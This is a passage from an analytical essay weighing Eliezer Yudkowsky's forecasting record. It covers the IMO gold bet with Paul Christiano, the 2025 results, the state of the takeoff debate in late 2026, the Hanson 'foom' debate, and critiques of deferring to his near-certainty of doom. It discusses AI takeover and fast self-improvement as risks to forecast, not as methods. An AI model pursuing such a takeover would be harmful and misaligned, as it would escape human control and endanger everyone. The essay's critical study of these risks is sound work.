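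Christiano then looked at past papers and noticed that four correct answers had sometimes been enough for gold. He raised his estimate to 8% for an AI winning gold at any olympiad from 2022 to 2025, provided it was built before the contest. He gave such an AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, which by his definition was usually the sixth. Yudkowsky gave no estimate for that.

In February 2022 Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, explained how he would score the result. Each man gets credit according to the probability he had given to what actually happened:

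If an AI wins gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

If no AI does: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano

One bit means that somebody who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. Christiano at first wrote that, then softened it because neither of them had thought carefully about the question and it would be reasonable not to update much. The bits measure trust in a forecaster, so gaining one does not double anyone's odds of doom.

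Bets like this one were also a slow way to learn anything. If 16% was the right probability, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, from each, so he would need about twenty to expect a gain of one bit. Christiano said that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. He was also uneasy that Yudkowsky wasn't the one with the contrarian opinion. A commenter had suggested that most people working in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%.

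### Gold in July 2025

Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold standard at the 2025 olympiad. Each solved the first five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025). The olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had no official collaboration with the olympiad, so it had three former medallists grade its model's proofs. A reader later reported under Christiano's post that the prediction market on the question had resolved to yes, with Christiano confirming, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

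No AI system, including the two companies' models, solved the sixth problem, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). The problem was in combinatorics and counts as the hardest under Christiano's definition, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen. He earned no bits because Yudkowsky had not bet against him. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in research mathematics, so the failure did not show a lasting limit on AI.

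The exam had also suited the models unusually well. Epoch AI compared its problems with those of earlier years, using difficulty ratings by a coach of the American team that go back to 2000. Only one other year since then had five problems as easy as the five that the models solved, and the sixth problem was among the three hardest. An earlier Google system had solved a harder problem than any of those five in 2024, when it reached silver-medal standard. Epoch AI concluded that the gold medals showed greater reliability more than any new ability. Christiano had worried from the start that an AI might win gold in a lucky year, which is partly why he gave gold twice the probability he gave to an AI solving the hardest problem.

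Bad luck explains only part of Christiano's miss. Before the contest, he had written on the page for Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that public progress in mathematics since 2021 had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought he had also made his final estimate too low because he wanted to stay consistent with his first, more extreme numbers. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, had also guessed too low. He recalled in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) that in 2021 he had forecast a score of only 30% by July 2025 on a much easier mathematics test, and had thought everyone else too optimistic.

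Yudkowsky deserves credit for beating Christiano and the Metaculus crowd. But he too had called the event unlikely, at least going by the 16% that Christiano used for scoring. Christiano had said beforehand that the question didn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence, since the two of them were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. The question also didn't test whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated proof. And an AI that can win a mathematics medal might be easy or hard to align.

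Christiano said in advance that if an AI won a gold medal, he would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. He would raise both by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems.

Even the full change would not have brought Christiano close to Yudkowsky's confidence in doom. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40% after a hard takeoff and 15% after a slow one, then a 30% chance of a hard takeoff makes the overall chance 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15, or 22.5%, which is about what Christiano published in 2023. Raising the chance of a hard takeoff to 50% brings the overall chance to 27.5%.

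Yudkowsky could fairly say that he never claimed to foresee such things. He told Christiano that his more confident statements were about what happens after AI has left behind the messy early progress he called the "atmosphere". Christiano accepted that their real disagreement might not lead them to predict different things before then. But he said, and repeated in 2022, that if so, Yudkowsky can't claim that events have supported his view. Yudkowsky's confidence then has to rest on his arguments.

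### The takeoff dispute in late 2026

Takeoff has not begun by Christiano's measure, because world output still grows by only a few per cent a year, far below 19%. Such slow growth fits Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would have little effect on the economy before catastrophe, but it would also fit a catastrophe that is decades away.

Measures of AI itself fit Christiano's view better. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and the best score on it had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points, about four months' progress at that rate. Eight days after its release, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and the leading systems come from the most active part of the field.

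But a smooth index doesn't rule out an abrupt change in what AI can do to the world. In the comments on the 2021 transcript, the writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that language models' scores for predicting text improved steadily, but nobody could have used those scores to tell when the models would become useful. Similarly, nobody knows which score on Epoch AI's scale would be enough for an AI to take over.

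Christiano also predicted in 2021 that coding assistants would gradually get less "crappy" and that AI would automate AI research step by step before the end of the world. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of AI research sounded like something that would happen only after the end of the world. Partial automation has now arrived quickly. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It is much less clear that AI can supply the ideas. In October Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain.

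If AI goes from its current level to far beyond human ability in two or three years, the world economy won't have time to double over four years first. Christiano's forecast would then be wrong even if every benchmark had risen smoothly. He conceded in 2021 that an upheaval as early as 2025 would prove him wrong. In the two-to-three-year scenario, researchers would have a few years to learn from weaker systems, less than Christiano hoped for but far more than the hour or month Yudkowsky imagined between an AI that is mediocre at improving itself and one that is great at it.

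## His earlier forecasts and how much weight they deserve

Christiano gave Yudkowsky two ways to show that twenty years of events had supported his intuitions. He could predict new events better than people without those intuitions, or he could set out his arguments in enough detail for critics to check. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano compares the second way to a dispute between mathematicians. If two mathematicians have opposite hunches about a theorem, and both formed them by proving similar theorems, they should settle the matter with a proof. Christiano also guessed that Yudkowsky would do slightly worse than him at predicting the answers to a random set of questions, and if the intuitions give Yudkowsky no advantage, he needs to explain why.

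### Predicting the end but not the path

One explanation is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner who plays a strong chess program can't guess its moves but can be sure of losing. Yudkowsky and Soares gave the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls" to *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their 2025 book. In *Resources for Part II*, another supplement, they write that the book's story about an AI called Sable "isn't a prediction" and that the future could go many other ways.

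This is a fair reply to anyone who expects Yudkowsky to forecast next year's products. But we can be sure the beginner will lose because people have watched thousands of such games, and we have no similar record of superintelligences in conflict with humanity. Confidence about the outcome therefore has to come from a theory, and a theory that deserves 99.5% confidence should usually have some consequences that people can check beforehand.

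The book's central claim would be false if somebody built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived, but that test comes too late to help anyone decide whether to build one. Yudkowsky offered a slightly earlier test in 2021, when he said his strong prediction was about AIs well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's most gifted mathematicians. He expected such AIs to take over and was less sure about weaker ones. If AIs clearly out-thought the best humans at everything for a few years and did not take over, that would be strong evidence against him. By late 2026, AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics but doing poorly when Epoch AI asked them to invent a training method, so he can still say that the test has not begun.

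Evidence from weaker systems should count too, if only a little. If the break-ins of 2026 support Yudkowsky, a year without any should have counted against him. Suppose alignment training kept working as models became much more capable, and that this was ten times more likely if alignment is workable than if it is hopeless. Someone 99.5% sure that it is hopeless would have to cut their odds from 199 to 1 to about 20 to 1, or 95%. A second, independent observation of the same strength would bring them down to 67%. Yudkowsky has said much more about which observations would not reassure him, including good behaviour in weak models and a slow takeoff, than about which would. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of the book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom" (listed as further reading in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*). "Unfalsifiable" is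 slightly too strong, but Yudkowsky has left people few ways to find out that he is wrong while the answer would still be useful.

### What counts as a track record

In May 2022, a forecaster who writes as Jotto999 accused Yudkowsky of taking credit for a forecasting record he did not have. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 counts forecasts as a track record only if they were published beforehand with numerical probabilities, are clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, and are numerous enough to rule out luck.

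Some of the remarks that prompted the complaint were about Metaculus, a forecasting site. Its users had just brought their expected date for AGI forward by several years, partly because of Gato, a DeepMind system that could handle language and play games. Yudkowsky wrote of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" that he had jumped ahead to six years before. He had also told Christiano that he "came off better than Robin Hanson" in a 2008 debate, and that Christiano could start building "a track record like this" by making bold predictions. Yet Yudkowsky would not publish his probabilities for when AGI would arrive. He feared they would be "stupider than my intuitions", though he acknowledged that his behaviour suggested a median well before 2050. Jotto999 answered that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that Yudkowsky could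 not know how good his intuitions were without testing them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, called the accusation an unfair exaggeration. Yudkowsky had said he understood AI better than Metaculus users did, which is different from saying he had a better forecasting record. Jotto999 accepted this and changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo also thought Yudkowsky was right about Gato, since it only combined already published components. But he agreed that Yudkowsky barely had a track record, and thought it reasonable for outsiders to trust Metaculus over either of them.

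David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, explained that he had always thought a system like Gato was possible but had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those particular tasks in one system. Once DeepMind did, he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. So at least some of the movement that Yudkowsky mocked was a sensible response to news.

Yudkowsky replied that he had made a prediction. After the first large shift, in April, he had asked what the Metaculus forecast would look like in three more years, which implied that it would move again. It moved about as far again within a month. He called this "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre objected that if the forecast had stayed put, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast was so volatile that a five-year shift at some point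 in three years was very likely anyway. The date for general AI went from 2036 in July 2022 to 2043 that September, and then back to 2038, according to a later comment by artifex, so a prediction of a large move in either direction would have been right.

Elizabeth van Nostrand offered a more sympathetic comparison in the same discussion. An investor can be right that a stock is overpriced but unable to make money from it, because she doesn't know when the price will fall. Yudkowsky may be in that position. But until the price moves, other people can't tell such an investor from one who is wrong.

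### Garfinkel's examples

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, looked at Yudkowsky's older forecasts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022) and argued that Yudkowsky had a habit of holding dramatic views with too much confidence. Garfinkel put the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, in percentage terms, and worried that newcomers were accepting Yudkowsky's much higher figure on trust.

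His oldest example dates from 1999, when Yudkowsky, aged about twenty, guessed that nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) would arrive "no later than 2010". He expected it to wipe out humanity unless a superintelligence came first. Partly for this reason, he founded the institute that became MIRI, whose original purpose was to build such an AI. In 2001 he expected his small team's AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute was also developing a programming language, Flare, which was described in its documentation as solving problems that no other language could realistically solve. Neither the nanotechnology nor the AI arrived on time.

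Two further examples depend more on judgement. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected a small project with little computing power to find a few deep insights and build a self-improving AI that would soon overtake the world. Garfinkel thought this extreme claim needed much stronger support than Yudkowsky gave. He also thought that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky was treating the arguments for AI risk as almost decisive, although they had important gaps and usually assumed a sudden takeoff. This second example is weak evidence of overconfidence, because Garfinkel himself cites Yudkowsky's recollection that his credence in doom was then around 50%, too low for someone who thought the arguments were decisive. Garfinkel's critics also denied that the arguments had ever needed takeoff to be sudden.

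Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a full review "would surely give a more positive impression". After a long discussion, he conceded that he had not properly defended his conclusion that Yudkowsky deserved no more deference than other experienced researchers. He also said he should have explained that he chose the examples because they were the first that came to mind, after he had read old documents and formed a poor impression. He was willing to drop a fifth example, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on consistent preferences to predict how advanced AIs would behave. But he still believed that Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

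The sharpest dispute was over the forecasts from Yudkowsky's youth. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One critic likened Garfinkel's use of these forecasts to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel replied that few people are led by their school essays to found an organisation and spend years trying to save the world. He thought Yudkowsky's early views obviously resembled his present one, and had found no sign that Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from the earlier episode. Yudkowsky has in fact discussed another of his 1999 forecasts, that a war would be fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He said it was unreasonable to expect a nineteen-year-old in 1999 to attach probabilities to forecasts when almost nobody around him did.

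Both sides overlooked the difference between predicting when a technology will arrive and predicting what would happen if it did. Yudkowsky was wrong about when nanotechnology would arrive, and about what his own team could do. He also wrote of the "virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" if nanotechnology came first, a claim that remains untested because the technology has not arrived. His present near-certainty is also about what would happen if somebody built a particular technology, and he now avoids giving dates. The old failures are good evidence against his dates, but weaker evidence against his conditional claims. They still show that he could plan his life around a badly wrong picture of the future.

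### The debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's largest body of old predictions comes from his argument with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They debated on Hanson's blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of more than 700 pages. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself so fast, within weeks or even hours, that it leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought this likely. Hanson expected many AIs and companies to improve together, as in the rest of the economy.

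In the discussion under Jotto999's post, Christiano said he thought Yudkowsky had been unusually good, and Hanson unusually bad, at predicting how soon AI would become powerful. Hanson had estimated about 300 years, after asking experts how far their fields had come towards human ability. One of them, Melanie Mitchell, had estimated that twenty years of work on reasoning by analogy had covered 5% of the distance. Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten of the letter puzzles used in her field, and it got only one wrong. He also favoured Yudkowsky's view that AI would come from general methods over Hanson's view that engineers would have to build up ability one speciality at a time.

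But Christiano thought Yudkowsky's forecast of who would build powerful AI looked bad. Projects already cost billions of dollars, and it seemed to him even less likely than in 2008 that nine people could take over the world. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that OpenAI had been small when it released GPT-2 and GPT-3. Christiano answered that neither model had come anywhere near taking over the world. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, Zack M. Davis counted about 290 names in its credits, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his own view.

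In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) went through the whole book and asked, for each disagreement, whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by what happened next. 1a3orn put Hanson slightly ahead, while Christiano put Yudkowsky ahead overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Who looks better | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
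| Is the Cyc database a promising route to AI? | no | yes | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | yes | slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky | 1a3orn |
| Will AI come from general methods? | yes | mostly from specialised ones | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
| Can AI systems easily share what they have learned? | no | yes, as designs converge | Hanson | 1a3orn |
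| Do improvements to one system help others? | rarely | yes | Hanson | 1a3orn |
| Does progress depend on vast computing power? | no, mainly on insights | to a large extent | Hanson | both |
| Could a small team overtake the world? | yes | very unlikely | Hanson | Christiano |

Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, a project to write down common knowledge by hand as millions of logical statements. He predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use "random human writings". He was wrong, since language models learn from such writings. Yudkowsky, who had dismissed nearly all of Cyc as "bogus", was most clearly wrong about computing power. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps one from 1996, but today's leading AI companies got there by spending enormous sums on hardware.

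Yudkowsky's successes in the debate are mostly reasons to have taken AI seriously early, while his failures bear more directly on how he expected the world to end, with one project suddenly pulling far ahead of the others. He has since acknowledged that AI became much more capable without improving itself than he had told Hanson it would. He added that this made it more plausible that AI would stay for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence, though he doubted that this helped. Someone who loses one argument for doom can still reasonably become more pessimistic if other news is bad enough. But his confidence in doom rose from about 50% to near-certainty while one of his main routes to it was becoming less likely, so the other news must be strong evidence to justify the increase.

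The debate is also a poor source of evidence because recollections of it can be wrong. Yudkowsky later recalled telling Hanson that humans design cars without a "Car Design Cortex", as a hint that intelligence is general. 1a3orn searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and did not find the argument. Beating Hanson on speed is also a modest achievement, since he still says that AGI could take a hundred years, according to *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, a commentary on a later debate.

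Christiano's other example is from physics. Yudkowsky predicted that physicists were wrong about the existence of the Higgs boson, which they found in 2012. Christiano mentions this because Yudkowsky makes confident claims about how scientific fields work and how much progress they can expect. It is a fair criticism of his judgement of experts, but weak evidence about how he handles near-certainty. In May 2022 LessWrong's bet registry listed two bets that he had lost and none that he had won. One was at even odds, and in the other he risked 1 to win 20, which makes sense for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is above 5%. Neither bet required him to be nearly certain, whichever one was about the Higgs boson.

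### What a longer record could reveal

People could directly test confidence as high as 99.5% if they had the right kind of record. Suppose a well-calibrated person makes ten independent claims and is 99.5% sure of each. The chance that all ten come true is 0.995¹⁰, or about 95%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 5%. If the person is right about only 90% of such claims, that chance rises to 65%. At least one failure is therefore about thirteen times more likely if the person is overconfident in this way than if they are calibrated.

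Success is much less informative. The calibrated person is only 2.7 times as likely as the overconfident one to get ten claims right in a row. Someone with a true failure rate of 0.5% would have about a 5% chance of making 600 such claims without a mistake, so ruling out a higher failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 600 successes in a row. Nobody has 600 resolved predictions about world-changing technology. A track record could therefore show that Yudkowsky's near-certainties are unreliable, but it could never show that he is reliable enough to justify 99.5% confidence.

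His old forecasts can't be put to even the first of these tests, because most came without probabilities. Some of the most dramatic were also hedged. He called the 2010 date for nanotechnology a guess, and said his 2001 timetable for AI was "only a guess" and depended on funding. He did give a number for the olympiad forecast, but it was only 16%. His verdict on Cyc did sound nearly certain, and he was right. Several of his mistakes are also not independent, since they stem from the belief that a few insights matter more than hardware or accumulated knowledge. And because Garfinkel went looking for failures, nobody knows how many successes there were. Five failures would be damning if he had made ten confident claims, but a calibrated person who made a thousand claims at 99.5% confidence should expect to get five wrong.

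### Whether to defer to him

Richard Ngo thought Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* drew the wrong lesson from all this. He argued in the comments that people with spotless records have mostly never made a big claim, and that anyone who breaks new ground will have a mixed record. He considered Yudkowsky one of the best few thinkers in the world on a very difficult subject. Many researchers in effective altruism, the movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo considered this stronger evidence than any of Garfinkel's examples.

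Garfinkel replied that an unusually innovative thinker need not be a reliable source of probabilities. By 2022 his readers already took AI risk seriously, and they needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%. He later pointed out that the first person to take the COVID lab-leak theory seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it's true. Pioneers can become attached to their ideas, and some are early only because they become confident quickly.

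Ngo answered that exact credences rarely change what people should do, and that finding the right considerations matters more. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. Preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone does little for humanity's long-term survival if AI is going to kill everyone anyway. Such work makes a lasting difference in only one case in 200 if the chance of doom from AI is 99.5%, but in one case in two if the chance is 50%. A donor who adopted Yudkowsky's number would therefore value the work a hundredth as much as a donor who put the chance at 50%.

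Ngo and Shah both thought Yudkowsky was overconfident, but they differed on how to weigh his views. Ngo wanted people to correct for the overconfidence and then give the rest of Yudkowsky's worldview substantial weight. Shah said that if he had no expertise in AI, he would be inclined to give significant weight to Yudkowsky's worldview as it stands. Another commenter thought that from 2004 to 2014 Yudkowsky had been about the best person in the world to listen to on AI risk, and suggested that readers conclude "we're probably doomed" but not that the chance of doom is 99%.

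Most people would not become nearly certain of doom even if they deferred generously to Yudkowsky. If a reader puts the chance of doom at 20% and averages that with Yudkowsky's 99.5%, giving his estimate a weight of three tenths, she gets about 44%. To reach 90%, she would have to give his estimate a weight of nearly nine tenths, leaving about a tenth for her own judgement and that of everyone else she trusts.
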